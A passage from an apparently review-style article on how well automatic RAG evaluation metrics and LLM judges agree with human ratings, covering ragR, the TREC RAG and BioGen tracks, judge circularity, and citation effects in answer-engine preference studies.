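Rehman and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about Ragas-style scores, describing agreement with human ratings as "strong to very strong" for all four metrics they tested. They compared the scores from their R package, ragR, with ratings from two annotators, using 30 questions on each of three texts: an anatomy textbook, a policy brief about social media and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged the answers.

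For faithfulness, the metric and the annotators gave the same label to between 90.1% and 93.1% of statements. But nearly all the statements were supported. The published agreement figures imply how many statements each annotator marked as unsupported, and so how well a checker would have done if it had marked every statement as supported:

| Source | Statements | Marked unsupported by each annotator | ragR's agreement with annotators | Agreement if all marked supported |
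|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy textbook | 131 | 11 and 5 | 90.1% | 93.9% |
| Policy brief | 175 | 15 and 7 | 93.1% | 93.7% |
| *Alice* | 77 | 8 and 5 | 90.3% | 91.6% |

In all three experiments, a checker that marked no statements as unsupported would have agreed with the annotators more often than ragR did. Judging from the figures, ragR marked only one statement in the policy brief as unsupported, and neither annotator had marked it.

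Answer relevance has the same problem. The annotators gave full marks to every answer about anatomy and every answer about the policy brief, so a metric that always gave full marks would have matched their ratings every time. ragR matched them on 90% of the anatomy answers and 80% of the policy brief answers.

The choice of statistic makes a large difference on data like these. Rehman and colleagues report Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1, which assumes that little agreement is due to chance when one label dominates. On the policy brief, AC1 for faithfulness was 0.926 and kappa was −0.010. The Pearson correlation between the same labels, coded as 0 and 1, would be about −0.02. Verdicts with very high agreement by AC1 would therefore show almost no correlation in a table like Choi and colleagues'.

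AC1 is worth reporting because kappa can be unstable when one rating accounts for most of the data. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) explains that small differences can then change kappa greatly, even pushing it below zero, and that the same problem affects Pearson correlation to a lesser degree. Rehman and colleagues explain their low kappas similarly. However, their two annotators had kappas of 0.60 to 0.75 with each other on the same statements, so people could largely agree on which ones were unsupported. ragR's kappas with the annotators were between −0.01 and 0.30.

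Raw agreement can overstate a judge's reliability on less extreme data too. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tests 21 judges on the MT-Bench benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human label 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would produce 69% agreement. Three equally common labels would produce only 33%, so one label was probably much more common than the others. The paper instead attributes such gaps to balanced labels.

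The best evidence for ragR comes from context precision, which depends on whether each retrieved passage was useful. Both labels were common for this metric, and the kappas were between 0.59 and 0.72. But context precision measures retrieval, so these results don't show that ragR can find errors in answers.

### Why the figures differ between studies

Easy questions are one reason. Rehman and colleagues deliberately used only questions that the source could answer, and they acknowledge that their systems mostly worked as intended. When answers are nearly perfect, raw agreement is high because the metric and the human raters keep choosing the same label, but correlations tend to be low because the ratings vary little. Brabant included questions without an answer, and Choi and colleagues used models as small as Gemma-3-4B, so both studies had more failures for a metric to detect.

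A sample with many obvious failures has the opposite effect. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) had a language model score answers from the Danish national encyclopedia's RAG system. They gave the lowest score whenever the system retrieved nothing. Whether the system retrieved anything explained 69% to 83% of the variation in the scores. If human raters treated such cases the same way, a metric that recognised only missing answers would correlate strongly with their ratings.

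Studies also differ in how much of the metric they test. Rehman and colleagues' annotators judged the statements ragR had extracted, so any mistakes in splitting the answers into statements couldn't reduce agreement. Choi and colleagues' human scores used GPT-5's claims, while each metric ran its own procedure. Brabant's raters judged whole answers.

The judge model may matter more than any of these. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Ragas with GPT-5.1 had correlations above 0.77 with each of the two experts, while Ragas with Qwen3-30B had correlations of 0.31 and 0.14 in Choi and colleagues' test. The two experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with each other, which suggests that the answers varied enough in quality for a metric to tell them apart. But the paper warns that 50 answers are too few to show whether Ragas can rank the 122 system configurations it tested.

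Different tools give different scores to the same answers. In *A Meta-Analysis of Evaluation Framework Reliability and Cross-Domain Generalization*, Neloy and Islam (2026) applied 20 evaluation frameworks to the same 200 sets of question, passages and answer. They attribute almost all of the variation in scores to differences between the frameworks and very little to sampling noise. Validating one tool's faithfulness score therefore provides little evidence about another's.

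### What the raters were asked

A correlation with "human judgement" means something different in each study, because the people were answering different questions:

| Study | Metric | Human judgement it was compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Brabant | Faithfulness, hallucination, answer relevance, usefulness | How good is the whole answer, from 1 to 5? |
| Choi and colleagues | Ragas faithfulness | What share of the claims does a passage support? |
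| Choi and colleagues | Ragas answer relevance | What share of the sub-questions does the answer cover? |
| Rehman and colleagues | Faithfulness | Do the passages support this statement? |
| Rehman and colleagues | Answer relevance | Does the answer address the question, whether or not it is true? |

Brabant's scale comes closest to measuring usefulness. The difference between a 4 and a 5 is whether the answer leaves out useful information or includes too much that is unimportant. But the same rating also covers accuracy and relevance, so a metric's correlation with it can't show whether the metric distinguishes a correct answer from a useful one. Rehman and colleagues told their annotators to give vague or evasive answers a 0 for relevance, which covers one common way an answer can be useless. Choi and colleagues' workers never judged an answer as a whole.

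None of the three studies asked people who needed the information whether an answer had helped them. Brabant's raters worked for the company but were specialists in language models. An employee with a customer on the phone might prefer a one-line answer that these raters would mark down for missing detail.

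## The TREC evaluations: support and coverage judged by people at scale

NIST, the US standards agency, runs a series of evaluations called the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). Research groups test their systems on the same questions and documents, and assessors trained by NIST judge the results. In 2024 TREC added a track for RAG. Its assessors score support and coverage separately for answers from dozens of systems, so the results show whether well-supported answers also tend to be complete.

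In the first year, groups answered 301 questions from the logs of the search engine Bing, in at most 400 words each. The organisers picked questions that call for long answers, such as how African rulers contributed to the triangle trade. Systems drew on 113 million web passages and had to link each sentence to the passages that supported it. Groups submitted 146 sets of answers, which TREC calls runs. NIST's assessors had time to judge 45 of them, on a few dozen questions.

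### Whether the cited passage supports the sentence

An assessor reads a sentence and the passage it cites, then chooses full support, partial support or no support. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues explain in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) that systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but assessors judged only the first so they could cover more questions. A sentence that combines two passages may therefore get only partial support even if its second citation covers the rest.

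Full support counts as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. Suppose the first sentence of a three-sentence answer has partial support, the second has full support and the third cites nothing. The scores add up to 1.5. Weighted precision divides this total by the number of judged citations (1.5/2 = 0.75), and weighted recall divides it by the number of sentences (1.5/3 = 0.5).

GPT-4o labelled the same sentence-passage pairs. For 22 questions, the assessors labelled the pairs from scratch. For another 14, they saw GPT-4o's label first and could change it, which the organisers call post-editing. The kappas below are calculated from the published counts.

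| | From scratch | Post-editing |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same label from assessor and GPT-4o | 56% | 72% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Assessors' share of "no support" | 35% | 31% |
| GPT-4o's share of "no support" | 18% | 19% |

The higher agreement under post-editing is weak evidence that GPT-4o was right, because people who see a label may accept it. Thakur and colleagues observe that assessors in this condition tended to agree with GPT-4o unless it had made an obvious mistake. The two conditions also used different questions.

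GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors. In the from-scratch condition, its labels averaged 0.64 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.53 for theirs. This mattered less for ranking the runs. Kendall's tau was above 0.79 in both conditions, so GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed on the order of roughly one pair of runs in ten.

To check whether GPT-4o or the NIST assessor was right when they disagreed, Thakur and colleagues had another person label 537 of the disputed pairs without help. In the from-scratch condition, this person agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of the pairs and with the NIST assessor on 31%. Some of the assessors' mistakes were oversights. For example, an assessor marked "no support" for an answer saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave exactly those ages. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as failing to distinguish police from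 security specialists.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative for this task. The result shows that a single assessor's label is an unreliable standard. But it depends on one person's judgments, and that person marked half of the disputed pairs as fully supported, so they may have been more lenient than NIST's assessors.

### Whether the answer contains the needed facts

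TREC measures coverage with a method from its 2003 question-answering track. An assessor lists short facts, called nuggets, and labels each one "vital" if a good answer must contain it or "okay" if it is worth including. For the question about the triangle trade, one vital nugget is "African rulers sold slaves to European traders", and one okay nugget is that their actions did lasting harm to Africa.

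Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, define the track's main score, which ignores okay nuggets and gives no credit for a nugget that the answer states only in part:

$$V_{\text{strict}} = \frac{\text{vital nuggets fully stated in the answer}}{\text{all vital nuggets}}$$

The nuggets come from a pool of passages that the competing systems retrieved. Assessors rate the passages for relevance, then write the list of nuggets from those rated at least "related". This took about two and a half hours per question, or about one hour when GPT-4o drafted the list and assessors edited it.

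Nugget scores are therefore not strictly reference-free, because the nugget list works like an answer key that someone has to draw up before any answer can be scored. The list also depends on the pool, so an answer gets no credit for an important fact that none of the pooled passages contained. Support scores need only the answer and its citations.

Citations do not affect the nugget score. If a model states a vital fact from its training data without citing a source, the fact counts in full towards coverage but lowers weighted recall for support.

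### Two meanings of coverage

RePASs also has a coverage score, the share of obligations in the retrieved passages that the answer states. The question of how long a firm must keep a complaint record shows how the two measures differ. Suppose its vital nuggets are that the firm must keep the record for six years and that this period starts when the firm receives the complaint. The possible passages are the six-year rule and the rule that firms must acknowledge complaints within five business days.

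| Retrieved passages | Answer | Obligation coverage | Vital nuggets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-year rule | Keep the record for six years from receipt | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Six-year rule, five-day rule | Keep the record for six years from receipt | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Six-year rule, five-day rule | Both rules, copied | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Five-day rule | Acknowledge the complaint within five days | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The first two rows have the same answer, but in the second the retriever returns one extra passage. That passage contains a duty that nobody asked about, and because the answer omits it, obligation coverage halves and the RePASs composite falls by 0.167. The nugget score doesn't change because the nugget list depends on the question. In the last row, the retriever doesn't return the rule that matters. The answer still gets full obligation coverage, but it contains neither of the facts the officer needs.

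The nugget score measures only recall, so copying an irrelevant rule, as in the third row, does not lower it until the answer reaches the 400-word limit. A borderline passage can also affect the nugget list. If an assessor rates the five-day rule as "related", the rule becomes part of the material for writing nuggets. It would probably produce an "okay" nugget at most, and the main score leaves those out.

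### Automating the nuggets

Pradeep and colleagues built AutoNuggetizer, a program that does both steps with GPT-4o. It reads the relevant passages, writes up to 30 nuggets, labels their importance and keeps the top 20. It then marks each nugget as fully, partly or not stated in each answer. In the fully automatic version, another program based on a language model, UMBRELA, identifies the relevant passages.

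On 36 questions, Pradeep and colleagues compared this automatic version with one in which people edited the nuggets and checked the answers. Kendall's tau between the two was 0.887 for ranking runs, but averaged only 0.490 for ranking the answers to a single question. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.490 would mean that about a quarter of the pairs were in opposite orders. The single-question average rose to 0.662 when people edited the nuggets and GPT-4o only checked the answers. Pradeep and colleagues accept that the automatic scores aren't good enough for finding faults in individual answers.

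On 20 other questions, people wrote the nuggets from scratch, and the tau for runs fell to 0.727. Some of the drop comes from having fewer questions, since a 20-question subset of the first group gave 0.826. The rest may come from the model-written drafts used for the first group, because assessors who edit a draft are likely to end up with something close to it.

GPT-4o judged nuggets more strictly than people did, although it had judged support more leniently. Given the same edited nuggets, it marked 27% as fully stated and 19% as partly stated, while assessors marked 36% and 7%. The main score counts a partly stated nugget as missing, so GPT-4o's more frequent use of that label lowers every run's score.

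### The 2025 results

For the track's second year, the organisers replaced search queries with requests of several sentences, generated from clusters of related queries. One request is about the effect of sports on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report nugget scores for 22 of the 105 requests and support scores for 17. They also divide each request into subtopics, and count a subtopic as covered if the answer fully states at least one of its nuggets.

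Assessors gave 20 runs both kinds of score. The table shows seven of them.

| Run | Support (weighted recall) | Vital nuggets | Subtopics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| wingii-v3-gpt | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| auto_plan | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Kun-Third | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
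| uema2lab_base | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

The run with the best support had the worst coverage. Its name suggests that it did not use a language model for at least part of the work, and it may have quoted passages much as the winners of the RIRAG-2025 competition did. The run with the best coverage, Kun-Third, had less than half as much support as that run. Across all 20 runs, Kendall's tau between support and vital nuggets is about −0.05, so how well a system's citations supported its answers was almost unrelated to how complete the answers were.

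The last run in the table included over a quarter of the vital nuggets, but its first citations supported almost nothing. It may have cited the wrong passages for correct facts.

In 2025 an open-weight model, GPT-OSS 120B, repeated the support judgements. Upadhyay and colleagues call it a reliable substitute for the assessors when ranking runs. It scored every run higher than the assessors did, but the increase varied widely. On weighted recall, the assessors scored the run gpt41 at 0.54 and the run lg_nt_q4d12l3_c at 0.48. GPT-OSS scored them at 0.60 and 0.79, which reverses their order.

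For vital nuggets, the published scores imply a tau of about 0.82 between the fully automatic and fully manual rankings of the 20 runs. The bias had reversed since 2024. GPT-4.1 now checked the nuggets, and it gave all 20 runs higher scores than assessors who used the same lists. Kun-Third, for instance, scored 0.39 with the assessors and 0.48 with GPT-4.1. The new kind of request may partly explain this, but a nugget score can't be compared with one from another year and another judge.

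### The dispute over LLM-made judgements

The main argument for automatic judging is scale. The 146 runs from 2024 contain about 44,000 answers. Writing nuggets by hand for all 301 questions would take around 750 hours, not counting the time to check the answers. AutoNuggetizer scored every run on every question for the cost of running GPT-4o.

The sharpest argument has been about relevance, the first step in making nuggets. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) compared UMBRELA's ratings of passages with those of NIST's assessors. 77 retrieval runs came out in much the same order under both sets of ratings, so the researchers concluded that UMBRELA can replace manual judgements for measuring the quality of a run.

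*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli et al., 2023) had drawn the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. It reported a tau of 0.86 with GPT-3.5 but still argued against giving up human assessors, because "LLMs are not people."

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, responded to the 2024 study using that study's data. Tau was 0.89 overall but only 0.51 among the 20 best runs, which are the ones a new system has to beat. About a quarter of the pairs among those 20 were in the wrong order. Clarke and Dietz concede that chance may explain some of the differences, since assessors had judged only 27 questions.

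Their second objection is circularity. A relevance judge, like the metrics that Deutsch and colleagues studied, can also do the task it scores. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) makes this argument: "Retrieval and evaluation are the same problem." A team can therefore run the judge, or something like it, inside its own system. One team in the 2024 track deliberately did this by having GPT-4o rate and compare passages before submitting them. Its run came fifth under automatic judging and 28th under human judging.

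Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team did the same. They re-sorted each run by UMBRELA's ratings and scored it twice, once with those ratings and once with human ones:

| Runs compared | Tau with UMBRELA inside every system |
|---|---|
| Best 60 | 0.63 |
| Best 20 | 0.44 |
| Best 10 | 0.38 |
| Best 5 | −0.40 |

Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA as judge but between 0.68 and 0.72 with people. Human assessors also preferred the new order, so the re-sorting did improve the systems. Honest developers therefore have good reason to adopt it, but once they do, the judge's scores no longer distinguish their systems.

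In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the argument from relevance to nuggets. They built a system that writes its own list of nuggets, finds a sentence for each and assembles a report. An LLM judge scored the reports against nuggets that people had written without help from a model. When the researchers gave the system those nuggets and let it filter its sentences with the judge's prompts, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure. The research team compared two of the system's reports, one written with this inside knowledge and one without, and disagreed about which contained more relevant facts.

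This is the extreme case, because a competitor would not normally have the full list of nuggets. But the system guessed some of the human nuggets without help, and guessing should be easier when a language model has drafted the list. Having people edit the draft is therefore only partial protection. Dietz and colleagues recommend blind evaluation, in which the nuggets and prompts stay secret.

*Eval-Pair Matrix* addresses the narrower worry that a judge favours answers from its own model. Judges caught planted errors in their own model's answers about as often as other judges did. But when an answer had avoided the planted error, the judge from the same model flagged it 4.3 percentage points less often than other judges did (95% interval 2.0 to 6.6). Such flags could be false alarms or real faults of another kind, so the difference may or may not be favouritism, but either way it would help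 systems built on the judge's model.

The 2025 scores show no sign of favouritism either. Three of the 20 runs have GPT-4.1 in their names. Replacing the assessors with GPT-4.1 raised the average vital score by 0.09 both for these three runs and for the other 17. This check is rough, because some of the 17 may also have used GPT-4.1.

Choosing a judge from another model family may not help much if the models all label in similar ways. When Thakur and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B label the disputed pairs, its kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60 in the from-scratch condition, and its kappa with the assessors was −0.20. A system tuned to score well with one of these models would probably score well with the other.

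The replies address bias towards a particular model but not the main objection, which is that a system containing the judge's method will score too high even if the judge isn't biased towards any model. Automatic scores are safest for comparing systems that developers built without using the judge. When developers may have used it, people still need to check a sample of the answers.

### Contradicting evidence as something to find

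RePASs penalizes any conflict between an answer and a passage. Medical studies often disagree, and a reader may need to know that they do. The sample answer for TREC's 2025 biomedical track says that most studies link enlarged tonsils to misaligned teeth, but that one study found no such risk. RePASs would probably penalize both statements, as it may when an answer gives a rule and its exception.

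*Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which systems have to find such conflicts. Systems received 194 sentences from expert-curated answers to 40 health questions. For each sentence, they had to search 26.8 million article abstracts for further supporting evidence and for contradicting evidence, and list the contradicting articles first. In the track's other task, where systems write the answers themselves, citing an article that contradicts the sentence still counts against them.

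The systems found support far more easily than contradiction. Under automatic scoring, the best F1 was 67.7% for supporting articles and 15.7% for contradicting ones. Experts judged the leading runs on ten questions. The organisers' baseline, which runs an NLI model over the search results, did best on contradictions, with 8.3% precision and 10% recall. The contradiction scores may be low partly because experts had already vetted the sentences, so little contradicting evidence exists for many of them.

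Search is another obstacle. *Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo et al., GE HealthCare, 2026) traces failures on this task to dense retrieval, which matches texts by the similarity of their vectors. "Enlarged tonsils cause misaligned teeth" and "Enlarged tonsils do not cause misaligned teeth" share a subject and nearly all their words, so their vectors are likely to be close. A similarity search can find both, but it needs a further step to tell which one contradicts the answer.

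## Answer engines: supported answers and answers people prefer

TREC's assessors judged whether citations supported an answer and whether it contained the needed facts, but they didn't say which answer they preferred. Researchers can study preferences with answer engines, which are search engines that write a reply with links to web pages, because ordinary users can rate a reply or choose between two.

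### Four engines in early 2023

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, audited Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. They sent each engine 1,450 queries, including past Google searches, recent questions from Reddit and essay topics from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. The 34 annotators rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that a reply was helpful and informative, a measure the paper calls perceived utility. They then checked each sentence against the pages it cited.

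Those checks give citation recall, the share of statements about the world that their citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support their statement. TREC's support scores are similar, except that they allow half marks. If two pages each support half of a sentence and together support all of it, both citations count in full, so combining sources doesn't lower an engine's score.

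Suppose an engine answers the compliance officer in three sentences. The first cites the six-year rule. The second cites the five-day rule and two pages that have nothing to do with complaints. The third cites nothing. Recall is 2/3 because two of the three sentences are supported, and precision is 2/4 because two of the four citations support the sentence they are attached to. An engine could raise its recall by citing every page it found, but its precision would fall sharply.

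On average, recall was 51.5% and precision 74.5%. The last column of the table measures how closely the statements copied the supporting text.

| Engine | Perceived utility | Citation precision | Citation recall | BLEU with the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% | 30.0 |
| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% | 28.6 |

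Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and perceived utility. The engines with the most accurate citations seemed the least helpful. But the correlation is calculated from only four averages, and the utility scores differ by at most 0.28 points. Four pairs of unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about one time in 25.

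The correlation between recall and utility is about −0.53, but it is negative only because of YouChat, which cited very little. Among the other three engines, higher recall went with higher utility. We also can't tell from averages for whole engines whether any one engine's better-supported replies were less helpful.

Liu and colleagues attribute the result to copying, because copied text is supported by its source whether or not it answers the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. Its citations were accurate, but its answer was of little use, much like the copied passages that won the RIRAG-2025 competition.

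The explanation fits Bing Chat better than the others. Across the four engines, similarity to the source correlated with precision at 0.80, but perplexity.ai copied least and still had the second-highest precision. The figures describe products from early 2023, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Later work uses far more votes and can examine individual answers.

### Citations and votes in Search Arena

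*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes in seven weeks. Users typed a question, saw replies from two anonymous models with web search, and could vote for the better one. The 11,650 users came from 136 countries. Only about a fifth of their prompts asked for a simple fact.

To find out what the voters rewarded, Miroyan and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength $\beta$ and predicts the winner from the difference. They added a term for some feature of the replies, such as the number of citations:

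$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z)}}$$

Here $z$ is the standardised difference between the two replies on that feature, and $\gamma$ is the feature's weight. For the number of citations, $\gamma$ was 0.209, so between two equally strong models, a one-unit advantage in citations raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. Length had a larger weight, 0.334.

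For about 800 conversations, a language model also compared each cited page with the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so voters favoured replies with more irrelevant citations almost as much as replies with more supporting ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational, so it doesn't prove that irrelevant citations won votes. Replies with more cited claims are usually longer and more detailed, which may also win votes. In some of the "irrelevant" cases, a model had inferred a claim that went slightly beyond the cited page, and a reader might find such an inference helpful.

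*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) looked only at the conversations in these data in which both replies cited at least one news source. Among those conversations, citation count no longer had a significant effect on preference, but people still preferred longer replies.

Researchers voting on answers in their own fields behaved differently. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gathered more than 20,000 votes on answers about scientific literature. The 102 researchers who supplied the initial votes had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and taken an hour of training.

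| Feature of the reply | Weight in Search Arena | Weight in SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |

In SciArena, a citation that failed to support the text hurt a reply with voters about as much as a supporting citation helped it. The voters' expertise is a likely explanation, but the platforms also differ in other ways. In SciArena, both models wrote in plain text from the same retrieved papers, so voters had fewer superficial differences to judge.

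Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons with stricter controls, holding constant the length of the replies, how much their content differed and how widely their citations were spread over different sources. Increasing the number of citations by one standard deviation then lowered a reply's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a wider spread of sources raised it by 1.8. Researchers seem to have disliked replies that cited the same few papers repeatedly.

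In a smaller dataset of 169 comparisons judged by annotators with PhD-level training, replies lost 10.1 points when their in-text citations did not match the reference list. A reader can spot a missing entry without opening any source, and Hou and colleagues warn that even experts may judge citations by such shortcuts. The four LLM judges they tested showed no comparable penalty for mismatches, and three favoured longer replies.

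### Usefulness and support in law and medicine

Votes combine everything a reader likes about an answer. In law and medicine, researchers ask professionals narrower questions, but few score the same answers for both usefulness and support.

*Efficient LLM Distillation for Bangladesh Legal Context* (2026) describes a legal assistant small enough to run on a phone. A practising lawyer rated 50 of its answers for accuracy, clarity and practical usefulness, giving an average of 4.16 out of 5, with no answer below 3. The automatic faithfulness score for the same system was 1.94 out of 5. The answers may have been sound but gone beyond the retrieved passages, the lawyer may have overlooked unsupported claims, or the scorer may have been too harsh. The two averages aren't enough to tell which, and the study doesn't report how the lawyer's ratings correlate with the faithfulness scores.

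An automatic judge can be too harsh. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a legal expert and two students blind-scored answers that an LLM judge had already scored. They considered 41.8% of the answers useful to a practising lawyer, while the judge passed only 8.8%. Yet the judge ranked 15 models almost exactly as a reference-based Ragas score did, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Agreement between two automatic scores is therefore weak evidence of whether lawyers would find the answers useful.

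*CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) found that groundedness and accuracy can also move in opposite directions on questions about Canadian case law. When the questions used a lawyer's wording instead of a layperson's, Gemini's answers became both better grounded and more accurate. Qwen's became better grounded but less accurate (0.414, down from 0.435), and Gemma's became more accurate but less well grounded. The benchmark's groundedness scores are somewhat noisy, so small changes may not be meaningful.

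The largest study, Soni and Demner-Fushman's *Automated evaluation can distinguish the good and bad AI responses* (2026), collected answers from 28 systems to 100 patients' questions about a hospital stay. Each system had an excerpt from a clinical note as evidence. Three medical students judged each of the 2,800 answers. By majority vote, 88.3% of the answers used the evidence, but only 45.9% fully answered the question.

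Soni and Demner-Fushman then ranked the systems by how much the wording of their answers overlapped with the note's important sentences, and compared those rankings with the students' judgements. The table gives Kendall's tau for two overlap measures and for BERTScore computed against a clinician's answer.

| Automatic measure | Tau with "answers the question" | Tau with "uses the evidence" |
|---|---|---|
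| SARI, compared with the note | −0.40 to −0.43 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| BLEU, compared with the note | −0.38 to −0.39 | 0.31 to 0.44 |
| BERTScore, compared with a clinician's answer | 0.52 to 0.56 | – |

The ranges come from two ways of combining the students' labels. A tau of −0.40 means that, ties aside, SARI put about 70% of system pairs in the wrong order for answering the question. The lowest-rated answers tended to rephrase the note without addressing the patient's question.

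This is the clearest evidence that answers closer to the source can be less useful, and it covers seven times as many systems as the 2023 audit. However, the comparison measured shared wording rather than entailment, so an NLI model or LLM judge might have done better. It also relied on people to mark which sentences of the note were important, so it was not fully reference-free.

Measurement error can't fully explain why support scores don't capture usefulness, because a judge can measure support fairly well. In *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, an LLM judge's faithfulness scores had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.90 with a clinical expert's, depending on the system.

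How well answers are supported sometimes varies too little to explain why readers prefer some to others. When Hussain and Nielbo had three people rate 100 answers from the Danish encyclopedia's system, faithfulness averaged 4.78 out of 5.

Other medical results are mixed. *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering* reports that Ragas ranked systems in broadly the same order as clinicians who didn't know which system had written each answer. However, the study compared only three systems, and one was clearly the worst. Fukui, Kawata and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a retrieval-augmented generation system*, tested answers to 100 questions about a Japanese hospital's nuclear medicine manuals. Ragas scores correlated only weakly to moderately with three specialists' ratings, even though the scores used reference answers.

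### Useful answers that lose points for support

One of the top-rated answers in Soni and Demner-Fushman's study was for the child of an 88-year-old woman who had hit her head. The child asked whether the antibiotics she received in hospital had been necessary. According to the note, an X-ray showed that she was developing pneumonia, and she improved on antibiotics. The answer included these facts and added that untreated pneumonia could have led to complications. A strict faithfulness check would mark the addition as unsupported because it isn't in the note, but it helps explain why the treatment was necessary.

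Three kinds of helpful content can lose points in this way. Suppose the officer's complaint arrived on 10 March 2020.

- **An inference:** "You must keep the record until March 2026." The date follows from the six-year rule, but a checker may not do the arithmetic.
- **A synthesis:** one sentence that combines the six-year and five-day rules. Metrics that compare single sentences may reject it.
- **A warning from outside the passages:** "If the client has gone to court, ask a lawyer before you delete anything." The passages don't mention court cases, but a careful colleague would.

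A good checker should accept the inference and the synthesis, since both follow from the passages. Low scores for these are errors. The passages don't support the warning, so a support metric should score it low, but that lower score isn't a sign of a worse answer.

Developers who optimise for support may therefore get answers that leave such things out. *Medical QA dialogue datasets in RAG systems performance evaluation and ChatGPT optimization* reports that clinicians rated answers written with retrieval above those written without it. The advantage was smaller for vague questions, such as one about unexplained fatigue. One reason it gives is that general-purpose models tend to stay within the retrieved evidence, which helps little when that evidence is diffuse.

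But a metric that simply gives credit for outside content would reward an invented warning as much as an apt one. Soni and Demner-Fushman had the students judge general knowledge separately, as appropriate, absent or conflicting. Appropriate knowledge made up 27.3% of the judgements and conflicting knowledge 3.8%. Developers need this distinction, but it was hard to draw, as the students' low agreement shows (a kappa of 0.16).

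### Preferred answers with poor support

In the opposite case, people choose an answer that its citations don't support. One view is that voters have information the metric doesn't use. Miroyan and colleagues point out that only the person who asked a question knows what they wanted. An answer can also be correct and helpful even if its link is badly chosen. Excluding ties, three expert annotators agreed with the original users on 68% of a sample of 100 votes, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

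Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in an ordinary chatbot arena and hid the citations. Voters had no clear overall favourite, but they significantly preferred the version with search for factual questions, presumably because they noticed that it gave more precise or more recent facts.

The other view is that fluent writing and a row of links mislead people. In the 2023 audit, annotators rated helpfulness before they checked any sources, as most users would. One engine's answer included the claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first direct image of an exoplanet, a planet outside the solar system. The NASA page it cited reported only that Webb had confirmed its first exoplanet. Someone who asks about Webb's discoveries is unlikely to know that these are different achievements.

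Li and Aral (2025) provide stronger evidence of this in *Human Trust in AI Search*, an experiment with 4,927 American adults. Participants saw AI-written answers to search queries on subjects such as vaccines and inflation, and the presence of reference links was assigned at random. Links increased people's trust in an answer and their willingness to share it, and broken or invented links had as large an effect as valid ones. Because of the random assignment, differences in the answers themselves can't explain the result.

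*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found, more encouragingly, that participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Perhaps the random citations were easier to recognise as wrong. Together, the two experiments suggest that people react to bad citations when they notice them, but miss many.

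Both experiments measured trust, which isn't the same as usefulness. *Trust Me on This* (2026) notes that a reader may find a tidy summary useful for an overview without trusting it for an important decision. The study's participants compared pairs of RAG answers of unequal quality and didn't always trust the better one more.

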